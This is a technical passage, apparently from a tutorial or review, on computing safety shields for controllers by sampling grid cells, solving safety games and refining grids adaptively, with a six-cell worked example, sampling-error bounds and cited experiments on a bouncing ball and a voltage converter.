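The safe set in their method must have no holes, since otherwise the outline could lie in the safe set while part of the interior fell into a hole. The same problem arises for a shield because unsafe cells may lie anywhere. The program would therefore have to record the cells inside the outline as well as those it passes through. In one dimension, the boundary is the cell's two ends, and the program would record every cell between the places where they land.

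Simulating only the boundary points of a cell saves a smaller share of the simulations as the number of dimensions grows. A $k$-dimensional cell with $n$ lattice points along each axis has $n^k$ points, of which $n^k - (n-2)^k$ lie on the boundary. With $n = 10$, that is 36 of 100 points in two dimensions, but about 738,000 of a million in six.

For smooth maps, simulating only boundary points can be very accurate. If every point of the boundary lies within $h$ of a sample, the basic covering argument gives an error bound proportional to $h$. Lew, Bonalli and colleagues (2023) prove a bound proportional to $h^2$ in *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set*, so halving $h$ cuts the bound to a quarter. Their theorem requires a starting set with a smooth boundary, which rules out boxes, and it bounds only the error of the convex hull. This is the smallest convex set containing the image,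 and it may include cells that the system cannot reach.

A jump inside the cell breaks the method. In the example with the window $[0.45, 0.50)$, both ends of the cell lead to safe successors, and the program would never simulate from the window. A continuous map can also break the method if it is not invertible. The map $s \mapsto (s - 0.5)^2$ sends both ends of the interval from 0 to 1 to 0.25 but sends the centre to 0, so simulating only the ends does not show how far the image extends. Liang and colleagues found this kind of failure in a network that is not invertible.

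A designer can check whether a neural network is invertible from its derivatives. A black-box simulator provides no equations to differentiate, so a designer who wants to sample only a cell's boundary must know from another source that no jump can happen within the cell. For the ball, this is true in free flight but not in cells where the ball would bounce before the next decision from some states and not from others.

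### Random outcomes in the simulator

So far, each action has had only one outcome from a given starting state, but the ball's bounces and the random walk's moves are random. Every possible outcome counts in the exact game, however improbable, so the program also has to sample the random outcomes.

The 2023 paper describes two ways to handle random quantities. One is to treat each random quantity as an additional dimension and sample it at even intervals. In the random walk, this adds two dimensions to the existing two, so taking $n = 4$ samples per dimension gives $4^4 = 256$ simulations per cell and action. The samples include the extreme values, which often determine whether an action is safe, but they can miss an outcome that arises only between two sampled values. This method also requires a simulator that accepts the random values as inputs.

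Alternatively, the program uses a single worst-case value. For the ball, this is the strongest damping, where a bounce keeps only 85% of the speed. This adds no simulations, but the designer must be sure that the value is the worst from every state. If the shield also had to stop the ball from moving too fast, the weakest damping would matter too.

Coshy instead lets the simulator draw random values as usual and repeats each simulation $m$ times. This needs no special code and works for any distribution, including unbounded ones. The developers chose this approach because detecting randomness automatically in UPPAAL models proved difficult. They set $m = 1$ for the ball, whose outcomes vary little, and $m = 20$ for the random walk and the voltage converter, which vary a lot.

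Repeated draws can miss rare outcomes. If an outcome has a probability of 5% and can occur from only one of the sample points, 20 draws from that point miss it 36% of the time. If it is equally likely from all 16 points in a cell, all 320 draws miss it less than once in ten million times. Draws also fall short of the extremes. The shortest fast move in the random walk covers 0.13, but the shortest of 20 draws covers about 0.134 on average. An opponent limited to the recorded moves therefore can't choose a move quite as bad as the worst one the random walk can produce, unless both distances end in the same cell.

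Repeating the simulation with new random draws can support a claim about how likely each outcome is from the lattice points, but not from the states between them, because the lattice is still not a random sample of the cell.

### What 99% agreement is worth

To measure how many transitions the lattice misses, Brorholt and colleagues computed the sampled successor sets for the ball at several cell widths and values of $n$, with heights up to 15 m and speeds up to 15 m/s. They then drew $10^8$ random states, simulated one random action from each, and counted how often the sampled relation contained the resulting transition. With $n = 3$ and cells of width 1 or less, it contained more than 99% of the transitions. Narrowing the cells also raised this percentage, but by less than adding points did.

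This shows that a few points per dimension capture most of what the ball does, but 99% is weak evidence of safety. A 120-second run contains 1,200 decisions. If 1% of transitions were missing and runs visited states as evenly as the experiment did, each run would make about 12 moves that are not in the finite game. The safety theorem covers only runs in which every move is in the game.

The figure is also an average over the whole range of heights and velocities. In most of that range the ball is far from danger and a missing successor makes no difference, so the average could stay above 99% even if the sampled relation were often wrong along the narrow edge of the safe set, where the shield has to force a hit. The experiment also weights each successor by how often random states lead to it, whereas the opponent in the safety game may pick a rare successor every time. The hit that works from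 0.17% of a cell could be absent from the record and lower that cell's agreement for the *hit* action by only 0.17 percentage points.

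## Filling the transition table and solving the safety game

Once the designer has chosen a grid and sample points, a program can build the shield automatically. It simulates every action from every cell, stores the results in a table, and deletes the cells from which the controller cannot stay safe. The shield allows the actions that never lead to a deleted cell.

### Filling the table

The table has a row for each grid cell and a column for each action. Each place in the table holds a sampled successor set, and each grid cell in that set counts as one entry. To find the successor set of a cell $C$ under an action $a$, the program simulates $a$ from every sample point in $C$ until the controller's next decision and collects the cells where the simulations end.

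In the 2023 paper, each simulation lasts one decision period. Coshy instead runs the simulator until the model reaches its next choice of actions, so the time between decisions can vary. Brorholt and colleagues tried this with a player who waits a random time between 0.05 and 0.1 seconds, and got a slightly different shield for the ball.

A system with a single state variable $x$ is small enough to solve by hand. The grid has six cells, $C_i = [i, i+1)$ for $i = 0, \ldots, 5$. Cells $C_0$ and $C_5$ are unsafe, and so is every state below 0. The controller has two actions:

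- *Hold* moves $x$ halfway towards 2.47, so $x' = 2.47 + 0.5(x - 2.47)$. The exception is a narrow window: if $x$ is in $[2.45, 2.50)$, it jumps to $x + 3$.
- *Drift* subtracts 2, so $x' = x - 2$.

With $n = 3$, the program simulates from the two ends and the midpoint of each cell. In $C_2$ these points are 2, 2.5 and just under 3. *Hold* takes them to 2.235, 2.485 and just under 2.735, all in $C_2$. The midpoint, 2.5, is just outside the window. The same calculation for the other cells gives the sampled table.

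| Cell | Successors under *hold* | Successors under *drift* |
|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ | $C_1$, $C_2$ | below 0 |
| $C_2$ | $C_2$ | $C_0$ |
| $C_3$ | $C_2$, $C_3$ | $C_1$ |
| $C_4$ | $C_3$ | $C_2$ |

No successor set may stay empty. The shield allows an action if all its recorded successors are safe, and an empty set meets that condition trivially. If a program skipped simulations because an action was unavailable in a cell, the solver would treat that action as safe. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) had to exclude a similar case from their definition of a safety game in *Permissive strategies*. In their games a player who cannot move loses, so the controller would win if its opponent were stuck in a forbidden position.

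### Which cells start out safe

The program also needs the set $W_0$ of cells that lie wholly inside the safety property $\varphi$. In the six-cell example, $W_0$ contains $C_1$ to $C_4$. Coshy finds $W_0$ by checking the sample points, which gives an exact result when the property is tied to a discrete location, as it is for the ball.

When the property depends on a continuous variable, $W_0$ is computed by sampling, so it may contain partly unsafe cells. Suppose the band $[2.45, 2.50)$ were forbidden, instead of being a place where the system jumps. The points 2, 2.5 and just under 3 would all pass the check, so $C_2$ would count as safe. The game would then let the controller stay in a cell where an accident can already have happened.

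This cannot happen with $n \ge 2$ if $\varphi$ is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its states. A convex set that contains all corners of a box contains the whole box. (Coshy moves the highest points slightly inward, which leaves a negligible sliver unchecked.) Upper and lower limits on single variables, like the water levels between 0 and 10 in UPPAAL's documentation, give a convex set. An obstacle in the middle of the state space makes $\varphi$ non-convex, and a small obstacle can lie between a cell's sample points.

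### Deleting cells until nothing changes

Write $\widehat{\mathrm{Succ}}(C,a)$ for the sampled successor set. The safe cells are the largest set $W$ that satisfies

$$W = W_0 \cap \{\, C : \widehat{\mathrm{Succ}}(C,a) \subseteq W \text{ for some } a \in A \,\}.$$

In words, a cell is safe if it starts out safe and has at least one action whose recorded successors are all safe. This is a fixed-point equation, with $W$ on both sides. To solve it, the program starts with $W_0$ and proceeds in rounds. In each round it deletes every cell that has no action whose successors all remain:

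$$W_{i+1} = \{\, C \in W_i : \widehat{\mathrm{Succ}}(C,a) \subseteq W_i \text{ for some } a \in A \,\}.$$

The program stops after the first round that deletes no cells. Every earlier round deletes at least one cell, so the number of rounds is at most one more than the number of cells in $W_0$. Brorholt and colleagues justify this step with Tarski's fixed-point theorem, which applies because enlarging $W$ on the right-hand side of the equation never shrinks the result.

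The deletions also produce the largest solution. Let $X$ be any set that satisfies the equation, and suppose all its cells remain so far. Each has an action that leads only to cells in $X$, so the next round deletes none of them.

In the sampled six-cell game, the first round deletes nothing. The controller can safely hold in $C_1$ and $C_2$, and can safely hold or drift in $C_3$ and $C_4$, so all four cells are safe. Smaller sets also satisfy the equation, including the empty set and $\{C_2, C_4\}$, where the controller drifts from $C_4$ to $C_2$ and then holds. A program that returned one of these smaller sets would still produce a valid shield for the sampled game, but it would needlessly exclude safe cells.

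If a cell is deleted in round $i$, the opponent can force the play from that cell into an unsafe cell within $i$ decisions. A ball that can no longer climb to 4 m may bounce for another ten seconds, or about 100 decisions, so its cell may be deleted only after dozens of rounds.

### Working backwards from the unsafe cells

Rechecking the whole table in every round wastes time. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) gives this naive method's worst-case running time as the number of positions times the number of moves. Coshy's grid for the ball has 1.43 million cells and up to 26 million table entries, so the worst case is about 37 trillion operations.

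The same paper describes a standard method whose running time is proportional to the number of moves alone. It keeps a queue of positions to remove and, for each of the controller's positions, a count of the moves that remain. To apply it to a shield, the program first reverses the table by listing, for each cell, the pairs of cell and action that can lead there. It then

1. puts all initially unsafe cells in the queue and gives every other cell a counter equal to its number of actions,
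2. takes a cell $D$ from the queue and looks up every pair $(C,a)$ that can lead to $D$,
3. forbids $a$ in $C$, unless it has already done so, and lowers the counter of $C$ by 1,
4. deletes $C$ and adds it to the queue if the counter has reached 0, and
5. returns to step 2 until the queue is empty.

If leaving the grid is unsafe, the program adds the extra cell that represents all out-of-bounds states to the queue with the other unsafe cells. It can take cells from the queue in any order without changing the result.

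The program handles each entry at most once, so its running time is linear in the number of entries. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives the same linear bound for computing an attractor, the set of positions from which one player can force a visit to a chosen target. Here the target is the set of unsafe cells, and the opponent's attractor consists of the unsafe and deleted cells.

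Each simulation adds at most one entry to the table, so the solver handles no more entries than there were simulations. Handling an entry takes a lookup and perhaps a subtraction, while a simulation follows the system through a whole decision period. The simulations should therefore take most of the computing time.

### The most permissive shield

When the deletions stop, the shield allows the following actions in each safe cell:

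$$\nu(C) = \{\, a \in A : \widehat{\mathrm{Succ}}(C,a) \subseteq W \,\}.$$

The backward method needs no extra step for this, because these are the actions it never forbade. In the sampled six-cell game, the shield allows only *hold* in $C_1$ and $C_2$, and both actions in $C_3$ and $C_4$.

Bernet and colleagues proved that every safety game has a largest winning strategy of this kind, which allows every play that any winning strategy allows. It depends only on the current position, so the shield does not have to store earlier moves. The strategy forbids only the moves that might lead to a deleted position. No winning strategy can allow those moves, because the opponent can force an accident from any deleted position. Allowing all other moves still wins, because the play never leaves the surviving positions.

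They also proved that essentially only safety games have a largest winning strategy. Suppose the player must eventually hit the ball. One strategy could let the player wait up to ten decisions, and another up to a thousand. A strategy that allowed every finite wait could never forbid waiting, so it would also allow the player to wait forever. A shield for such a goal would have to set an arbitrary deadline.

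The most permissive shield enforces only safety, so any progress towards a goal has to come from the reward. A permissive strategy may include infinite loops, according to UPPAAL's documentation. In the six-cell game, for example, an agent in $C_2$ can only hold, and in the sampled table holding keeps it there forever.

The shield is also "most permissive" only relative to the table. Alshiekh and colleagues show that whenever their shield forbids an action, some environment that fits the finite description would make that action risky, though the real environment may be milder. If the environment does something the description rules out, their game moves to a "paradise state" from which the controller always wins, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the description. A missing successor has the same effect in a sampled game, since the opponent cannot play a move that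 is not in the table.

### How one missing entry reverses the result

The exact table for the six-cell example has one more entry than the sampled table. States in the window jump from $C_2$ to values between 5.45 and 5.50, so *hold* can also lead from $C_2$ to $C_5$. With this entry, the program deletes all four cells.

| Order of deletion | Cell | Successors under *hold* | Successors under *drift* |
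|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $C_2$ | $C_2$, **$C_5$** | $C_0$ |
| 2 | $C_1$ | $C_1$, $C_2$ | below 0 |
| 3 | $C_3$ | $C_2$, $C_3$ | $C_1$ |
| 4 | $C_4$ | $C_3$ | $C_2$ |

$C_2$ is deleted first because *hold* may lead to $C_5$ and *drift* leads to $C_0$. Then $C_1$ has no safe action, since *hold* may lead to $C_2$ and *drift* leaves the grid. $C_3$ remains until $C_1$ is deleted because the controller can still drift to $C_1$. Once $C_3$ is deleted too, both actions in $C_4$ lead to deleted cells. The exact game has no safe cell, and this result is not too pessimistic for this system, because *hold* pulls every state towards 2.47, which lies inside the window.

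Measuring how often the table agrees with the simulator would not have revealed the problem. The window covers 5% of $C_2$ and matters under only one of the two actions. If a tester drew random states from $C_1$ to $C_4$ and random actions, as Brorholt and colleagues did for the ball, the sampled table would contain 99.4% of the resulting transitions. Yet solving the game with this table gives the wrong answer for all four cells, because the error from one missing transition spreads backward from cell to cell.

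Adding points can also flip the result back and forth. The window sits at the same place in $C_2$ as in the earlier one-cell example. With $n = 12$, the program finds the window and leaves no safe cell, but with $n = 13$ it misses the window and produces the same faulty shield as with $n = 3$. The voltage converter described earlier shows a similar reversal in a more realistic model.

### Which entries matter

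Most gaps in a table do less damage than the one in $C_2$. In the exact six-cell table, three successor sets, all under *hold*, have two members each. Sampling could miss any one of these six entries and still find a successor for every cell and action. Solving the game again without each entry in turn gives the following results.

| Missing entry under *hold* | Cells that count as safe |
|---|---|
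| Nothing missing | None |
| $C_1$ to $C_1$ | None |
| $C_1$ to $C_2$ | $C_1$, $C_3$, $C_4$ |
| $C_2$ to $C_2$ | None |
| $C_2$ to $C_5$ | $C_1$, $C_2$, $C_3$, $C_4$ |
| $C_3$ to $C_2$ | $C_3$, $C_4$ |
| $C_3$ to $C_3$ | None |

Three of the six gaps change nothing, because the remaining entry in the same set still leads to a deleted cell. The other three make an unsafe action look safe. For example, if the entry from $C_1$ to $C_2$ is missing, the controller seems able to hold in $C_1$ forever. It can also reach $C_1$ from $C_3$ by drifting, and $C_3$ from $C_4$ by holding, so the error makes $C_1$, $C_3$ and $C_4$ look safe.

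The same gap can be harmless in another table. If the program simulates only from the lower end of each cell, it misses the entries from $C_1$ to $C_2$ and from $C_3$ to $C_3$, as well as the jump to $C_5$. The finished shield is still identical to the one from the sampled table with $n = 3$. Without the jump, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are both safe, so the other two missing moves would not have helped the opponent. A designer therefore can't judge a missing entry on its own, because its effect depends on whether the cell it leads to is safe, which depends on the rest of the table.

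On a large grid, most missing entries probably lead to cells that are safe anyway. In the 2023 shields for the random walk and the ball, most cells are either unsafe or allow both actions, and the shield forces a particular action only in a small region. This fits the earlier comparison in Brorholt's thesis, where sampling many more points changed the result in very few cells. But the six-cell example shows that the method does not guarantee that missing entries are harmless. In a system where every path to safety runs through a few cells, a missing entry for one of them could affect the whole grid.

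Extra entries, for moves that the real system cannot make, have the opposite effect. If the sampled six-cell table wrongly listed $C_5$ as a successor of $C_4$ under *drift*, all four cells would remain safe because the controller could still hold in $C_4$, but the shield would needlessly forbid *drift* there. Elsewhere in the table, an extra entry can remove the shield altogether. If the window did not exist but the table listed $C_5$ as a successor of $C_2$ under *hold*, the program would delete all four cells in the same order as before.

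Brorholt and colleagues ran into this problem when they built the ball's table with JuliaReach, a tool that computes a superset of the reachable states. With cells of width 0.01 and a time step of 0.002, the table had so many extra successors that the starting state counted as unsafe. Halving the time step gave a usable shield. A designer notices this kind of error at once because the starting state has no allowed action, but a missing entry is harder to notice because the program still returns a shield, often a more permissive one.

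## Refining the grid near the edge of the safe set

Sometimes the solved game leaves the starting state with no safe action, or the shield forbids actions that look harmless. Either the cells are too wide, or no controller could do better on this system. If the cells are too wide, the designer can often repair the shield by splitting a small fraction of them.

### A coarse grid or a hopeless system

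If a starting state is unsafe in the game, adding more sample points cannot make it safe, because the opponent can already win using only true successors. The designer has to change the cells instead.

In the exact game, splitting cells into smaller ones never shrinks the safe set. Each piece can reach only parts of the cells that the original cell could reach, so an action that was safe in the original cell is safe in every piece. If the safe set grows, the old grid was too coarse.

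With exact successor sets, the safe set cannot shrink after such a split, so if it does shrink, the old table was missing successors. In the six-cell example, sampling with $n = 3$ made cells $C_1$ to $C_4$ look safe. Halving every cell and sampling again with $n = 3$ puts a point just below 2.5, inside the window, and the program then deletes every cell.

If refining the grid changes nothing, the designer has learned less. No grid works for the six-cell system. But Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) note in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that even with a sound abstraction, failing to find a controller does not prove that none exists for the real system. Brorholt and colleagues also point out that a change of coordinates may succeed where every ordinary grid fails.

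*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) classifies more cells by computing a best case as well as a worst case. In the best case, the opponent helps the controller by picking the most favourable successor. If an accident is unavoidable even then, no state in the cell is safe, so splitting it is pointless. A cell that fails in the worst case but not in the best case remains unresolved.

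Their proof holds only if the successor sets contain every real successor. A sampled table could miss the one successor that offers a way out, so a cell that fails in the best case is probably lost, but not certainly. The designer can also look for a counterexample by training an unshielded agent in the simulator. If the agent survives many long runs from the starting state, the problem is more likely to be the grid.

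### The converter that lost its shield

The voltage converter whose shield disappeared under denser sampling raises 10 volts to 15 by switching between storing energy in an inductor and releasing it. Its output must stay within half a volt of 15. Brorholt and colleagues built its shield at three cell widths.

| Width | Cells | $n = 2$ | $n = 3$ | $n = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 310,000 | Shield, 41 s | Start unsafe, 1 min 50 s | Start unsafe, 3 min 30 s |
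| 0.02 | 1.7 million | Shield, 3 min 43 s | Shield, 8 min 59 s | Shield, 18 min 11 s |
| 0.01 | 7.0 million | Shield, 15 min 48 s | Shield, 38 min 26 s | Shield, 1 h 19 min |

For every shield in the table, including the one from $n = 2$ at width 0.05, the 99% confidence interval for the probability of a safe run was [99.9995%, 100%].

The results for $n = 3$ and $n = 4$ show that the exact game at width 0.05 has no safe action in the starting state, so $n = 2$ produced a shield only because it missed some successors. That shield may still have kept the converter safe, since the exact game is pessimistic, but the safety theorem does not guarantee this. At width 0.02 the cells are narrow enough that the controller can win even against the extra moves found with $n = 3$ and $n = 4$.

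The converter's problem appeared only with a denser sample, which took under two minutes. The oil pump's problem was obvious immediately, because at a cell width of 0.2 even $n = 2$ left the starting state unsafe. Halving the width gave a shield that passed its tests, but raised the number of cells from 280,000 to 1.1 million and the time from about 3 minutes to 32.

### Splitting only some of the cells

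Narrowing every cell is wasteful if most of them are far from the edge of the safe set. Brorholt and colleagues say their method does not depend on cells of equal size, so an adaptive version could narrow only the cells near the edge.

1. Solve the game on a coarse grid.
2. Select the deleted cells that border on safe ones. To make the shield more permissive, also select safe cells near the edge where it forbids an action.
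3. Cut each selected cell in two.
4. Simulate from sample points in the new cells. Simulate again from every cell that had a split cell among its successors, since the table does not show which half it reaches.
5. Solve the game again, with all the deleted cells that lie inside $\varphi$ put back in, because a split elsewhere may have made them safe.
6. Repeat from step 2.

If the program stores the exact endpoint of each simulation, it can look up each endpoint's new cell instead of repeating the simulations in step 4. For Coshy's ball, it would store about 26 million endpoints, which take up about 410 megabytes at 8 bytes per coordinate.

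To illustrate the procedure, we change the six-cell example so that *hold* pulls the state towards 2.2 instead of 2.47, and keep *drift* and the window $[2.45, 2.50)$ the same. The controller can now stay safe from every state between 1 and 5 except those in the window and those in $[2.70, 2.80)$, which *hold* sends into the window. These two intervals have a total length of 0.15.

On the original grid, the exact game still deletes every cell, so no deleted cell borders a safe one. The program can instead split the cells deleted in the first round. It splits $C_2$ first, and then the lower half of $C_2$. Once some cells are safe, suppose it splits every deleted cell.

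| Cells between 1 and 5 | Deleted states | Total length deleted | Uniform grid with equally small cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All | 4 | 4 cells |
| 5 | All | 4 | 8 cells |
| 6 | 2.25 to 3 | 0.75 | 16 cells |
| 8 | 2.375 to 3 | 0.625 | 32 cells |
| 11 | 2.4375 to 2.5 and 2.625 to 2.875 | 0.3125 | 64 cells |

The uniform grids delete the same states in every row except the last, where 64 equal cells delete states covering a length of 0.25. The second row shows that splitting can still help after a round that changes nothing, since the next round marked most of the states safe.

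If the program had followed step 2 literally, it would never have split the cell $[2.5, 2.75)$ in the grid of 8 cells, even though most of that cell is safe. The cell lies between two deleted cells. The states just below 2.5 are in the window and *hold* takes 2.75 into the window, so both neighbours stay deleted however often the program splits them. The program would also never have recovered the states from 2.8 to 3, which *hold* sends to $[2.5, 2.75)$.

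In a system with jumps, whether a cell is safe may depend on cells far away, so its neighbours' safety is a poor predictor of its own. Tabbara and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting every unresolved cell, wherever it lies.

### Where to cut and when to stop

Cutting a cell in half along all $k$ dimensions makes $2^k$ new cells, while a single cut makes two. Tabbara and colleagues cut each unresolved cell across its longest side. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) gives a similar rule for unresolved boxes, with some randomness in where the cut falls. Cutting the longest side keeps cells from becoming long and thin, but sides in different units, such as m and m/s, can't be meaningfully compared unless the designer rescales them.

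The longest side can also be the wrong one to cut. On the energy grid for the ball, the limit at 39.24 runs parallel to the velocity axis, so cutting a cell's velocity range does not help locate the limit. A program that keeps its samples could compare the starting points that led to safe cells with those that led to deleted ones, and cut along the dimension that best separates the two groups.

Tabbara and colleagues stop splitting a cell once it reaches a minimum size, and treat any cell still unresolved at the end as unsafe. A shield designer may stop earlier, when the starting state is safe and the agent has enough freedom to do its job. Some limit is always necessary, because a cell that straddles the true edge of the safe set stays unresolved at any size.

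### What the large cells hide

With $n$ points per dimension in every cell, the largest cells have the sparsest samples, so they are the most likely to look safe by mistake. The program never splits a cell that looks safe. In the original six-cell example with $n = 3$, adaptive refinement would split nothing because all four cells look safe. The program would return the faulty shield, although halving every cell would have exposed the fault.

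One remedy is to space the points equally everywhere, so that large cells get more of them. This loses most of the reduction in simulations, though the game still has fewer cells. As a precaution that needs fewer simulations, the program can pick some large safe cells at random in each round and sample them densely. If it finds a new successor, it should split that cell too.

*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar way of concentrating samples to fit a function whose level set encloses the safe states. In a two-dimensional linear example, the procedure started with 36 points on a grid with a spacing of 0.25. It then added points where the fit violated its constraints most, and later along the current edge of the safe set, for a total of 453. Most of the refinement was near that edge. A linear system has no hidden windows, so sparse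 samples in the interior are much less risky there than in a hybrid system.

### How much splitting saves

In two dimensions, the edge of the safe set is a curve that touches on the order of $N$ of the $N^2$ cells in an $N \times N$ grid. A curve that rises steadily from corner to corner touches at most $2N - 1$ cells, or 2,047 of 1,048,576 when $N = 1{,}024$.

Suppose the program starts with 16 × 16 cells and, in each round, cuts every cell that the curve touches into four. After six rounds, the smallest cells are the same size as those of the large grid, but there are at most 6,286 cells, about 167 times fewer. The program has sampled at most 8,296 cells, counting those it later split.

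In a $k$-dimensional grid with $N$ cells along each dimension, the edge of the safe set touches about $N^{k-1}$ of the $N^k$ cells. Refining only near the edge therefore saves roughly one dimension's worth of cells, which helps a lot in two dimensions but is not nearly enough in six.

Tabbara and colleagues give figures for a car that drives around an obstacle at constant speed, with steering as its only control. On a uniform grid of 120 × 120 × 120 cells, their program certified 973,616 cells as safe and 464,032 as lost. Only the remaining 17%, which were unresolved, needed further splitting. They then applied their adaptive method to four other systems, where the controller also had to reach a target.

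| System | Dimensions | Share of state space resolved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 2 | 97.7% | 292 s |
| Aircraft evading a pursuer | 3 | 88.0% | 1,301 s |
| Point mass moving in a plane | 4 | 94.3% | 1,910 s |
| Car with speed and steering angle | 5 | 11.5% | 64 s, then out of memory |

The last computation used up 18 gigabytes in its ninth round of splitting.

Using fewer cells does not always save time. For the constant-speed car with a target to reach, Tabbara and colleagues needed 2.7 seconds on the uniform grid of 1.7 million cells. ROCS 2.0, an existing tool that splits cells adaptively, took 18 seconds with a similar minimum cell size and certified less. Because these are different programs, the comparison provides little evidence about adaptive splitting itself. But looking up a state's cell is faster on a regular grid than in a record of how the cells were split.

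### Keeping several grids at once

A program can lay several complete grids over the same space, instead of cutting cells one by one, and use the coarsest grid that works in each region. Control theorists call this multi-layered abstraction-based synthesis. In *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications*, Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues (2018) double both the cell width and the time between decisions from each layer to the next. They lengthen the time because many states would not leave a wide cell in a short step, and the opponent could keep the play there.

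An earlier algorithm solved the game completely on the coarsest grid before moving to a finer one, so it could use coarse cells only where they were safe without relying on finer ones. Hsu and colleagues instead run one round of deletions on each grid, from coarsest to finest, and record on the finest grid which states survived on any of them. They then return to the coarsest grid with that record. A coarse cell deleted earlier can come back if all its states have so far proved safe on finer grids. The process ends when a full pass changes nothing.

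The lazy algorithm computes successors on a finer grid only for states that it could not keep in the safe set using any coarser layer. Hsu and colleagues prove that the result covers at least everything that the finest grid alone would cover. In an example with obstacles, the algorithm covered almost the whole safe set with coarse cells and used finer ones only around the obstacles and along the edge. It took half as long as the earlier algorithm.

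They also tested it on a voltage converter whose finest grid has 800 × 800 cells. With six layers, cells from the two coarsest layers covered most of the safe set, and the lazy algorithm was much faster than a tool that used the finest grid alone. With one layer, its overhead made it slightly slower than that tool. From eight layers on, the extra, coarser layers produced no safe cells.

Using different time steps on different layers is awkward for a shield. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (2018) explains that ordinary refinement needs a single transition system with one time step, so layers with different steps need separate controllers. On the coarsest of six layers, an agent would have to keep the same action for 32 of the shortest periods. If the agent must be free to choose a new action every 0.1 seconds, the designer has to use that period on all layers and accept that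 an agent in a wide cell will often still be in it after one step.

### Splitting where the model's behaviour changes most

In *Data-driven abstractions via adaptive refinements and a Kantorovich metric*, Banse, Romao and colleagues (2023) choose splits without reference to an unsafe set. They assume that each state produces an output from a short list, and group states by the outputs that follow. They then build a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each group to each other group. In every round, the program tries splitting each group by one more output, builds the resulting chain, and keeps the split whose chain is farthest from the current one.

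One chain's distribution over output sequences can be turned into another's by moving probability between sequences. Each move has a weight equal to the probability moved times $2^{-l}$, where $l$ is the position at which the two sequences first differ. The distance between the chains is the smallest possible total weight. Suppose one chain produces 00, 01, 10 and 11 with probability 1/4 each, and another produces 01 and 10 with probability 1/4 each and 11 with probability 1/2. Moving 1/4 from 00 to 11 gives the smallest total. These sequences differ in the first position, so the distance is $\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac18$.

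In their example, three splits gave five groups that reproduced the system's behaviour exactly, whereas sequences of four outputs allow up to 16 groups. When they added a controller and a reward, the expected reward rose from 14.5 to 18.9 with the first split and to 19.1 after all three. *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems via a Cantor-Kantorovich metric* (2024) generalises the procedure to any distance between models and suggests looking several splits ahead instead of one.

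This method suits an agent that maximises average reward better than it suits a shield, because its distance measure weights each difference by its probability. A rare fatal jump therefore counts for less than a common harmless one. Banse and colleagues also assume exact transition probabilities and leave the error from finite samples to later work.

### Confidence after choosing the cells

A PAC bound on the missed mass assumes that the cells were fixed before the program drew its random points. Adaptive refinement breaks this assumption because the sampled points determine the cell boundaries. Suppose a cell consists of very thin alternating strips of harmless and fatal starting states, with each kind filling half the cell. The program draws 100 random points and keeps cutting the cell until no piece contains both harmless and fatal sampled points. About half the pieces then look safe,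 but about half the states in each one are fatal.

Drawing new points whenever a cell is created does not solve the problem. The program keeps a cell if its points look safe and splits it if they don't, so the final cells include those whose points happened to miss the danger.

The simplest solution is to use the adaptive samples only for choosing the grid. The designer then freezes the grid, draws fresh random points in every final cell, adds any new successors to the table, and solves the game one last time. Successor cells have to stay frozen too, because splitting one later would turn one recorded outcome into two, and the fresh points may have reached only one of them.

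Alternatively, the designer can correct for every cell that the program might have produced. In the two-dimensional example with 16 × 16 cells and six rounds of quartering, there are 1,398,016 possible cells, or about 2.8 million cell-action pairs with two actions. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of pairs gives a bound that holds for all pairs at once, provided that the designer counts successors on the finest possible grid. The part of the sample size that depends on $\delta$ grows only with $\ln(1/\delta)$, so for $\delta = 0.01$ the correction makes that part about four times as large.

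## How many samples a cell needs

Once the grid is fixed, the designer must choose how many fresh random points to draw in each cell. The number depends on how much missed mass the designer will accept, and even more on what they know about where the system can go. For the same ship, it ranges from about 300 to more than 23,000 points per cell and action.

### Missing one region

Suppose a share $\mu$ of a cell's states leads to an unsafe successor. One random point misses these states with probability $1-\mu$, so $M$ independent points all miss them with probability $(1-\mu)^M$. The window in the six-cell example fills 5% of $C_2$. The chance of missing it is 4.8% with 59 points and below one in a million with 270.

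Since $(1-\mu)^M \le e^{-\mu M}$, a designer who accepts a probability $\delta$ of missing the region needs at most $\ln(1/\delta)/\mu$ points, rounded up. For the window, this bound gives 60 and 277, slightly more than the exact numbers.

This calculation only works for a region fixed before the points are drawn. The region the program misses depends on which points it draws, and it can be much larger. Suppose a cell has 1,000 equally likely successors. Any 50 chosen in advance have a total probability of 5%, and 59 points will reach at least one of them about 95% of the time. But 59 points can reach at most 59 successors, so the successors they miss have a total probability of at least 94.1%.

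### From one region to a whole successor set

To bound the missed mass, the designer must consider every set of successors the program might record. Let $n_x$ be the number of cells and $n_u$ the number of actions. For a given cell and action, let $P(J)$ be the probability that a random point in the cell leads into the set of cells $J$.

1. Take any fixed $J$ that leaves out more than $\mu$, so that $P(J) < 1-\mu$. The probability that all $M$ points lead into $J$ is at most $(1-\mu)^M \le e^{-\mu M}$.
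2. If the sampled successor set leaves out more than $\mu$, then it is one of these sets $J$, and all $M$ points lead into it by construction. The missed mass can therefore exceed $\mu$ only if the event in step 1 happens for at least one $J$.
3. There are $2^{n_x}$ sets of cells, so the probability of this is at most $2^{n_x} e^{-\mu M}$.
4. The program repeats the procedure for $n_x n_u$ pairs of cell and action. The probability that any of them has a missed mass above $\mu$ is at most $n_x n_u 2^{n_x} e^{-\mu M}$.

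Setting this last expression to at most $\delta$ and solving for $M$ gives the bound of Devonport and colleagues:

$$M \ge \frac{1}{\mu}\left(n_x \ln 2 + \ln\frac{n_x n_u}{\delta}\right).$$

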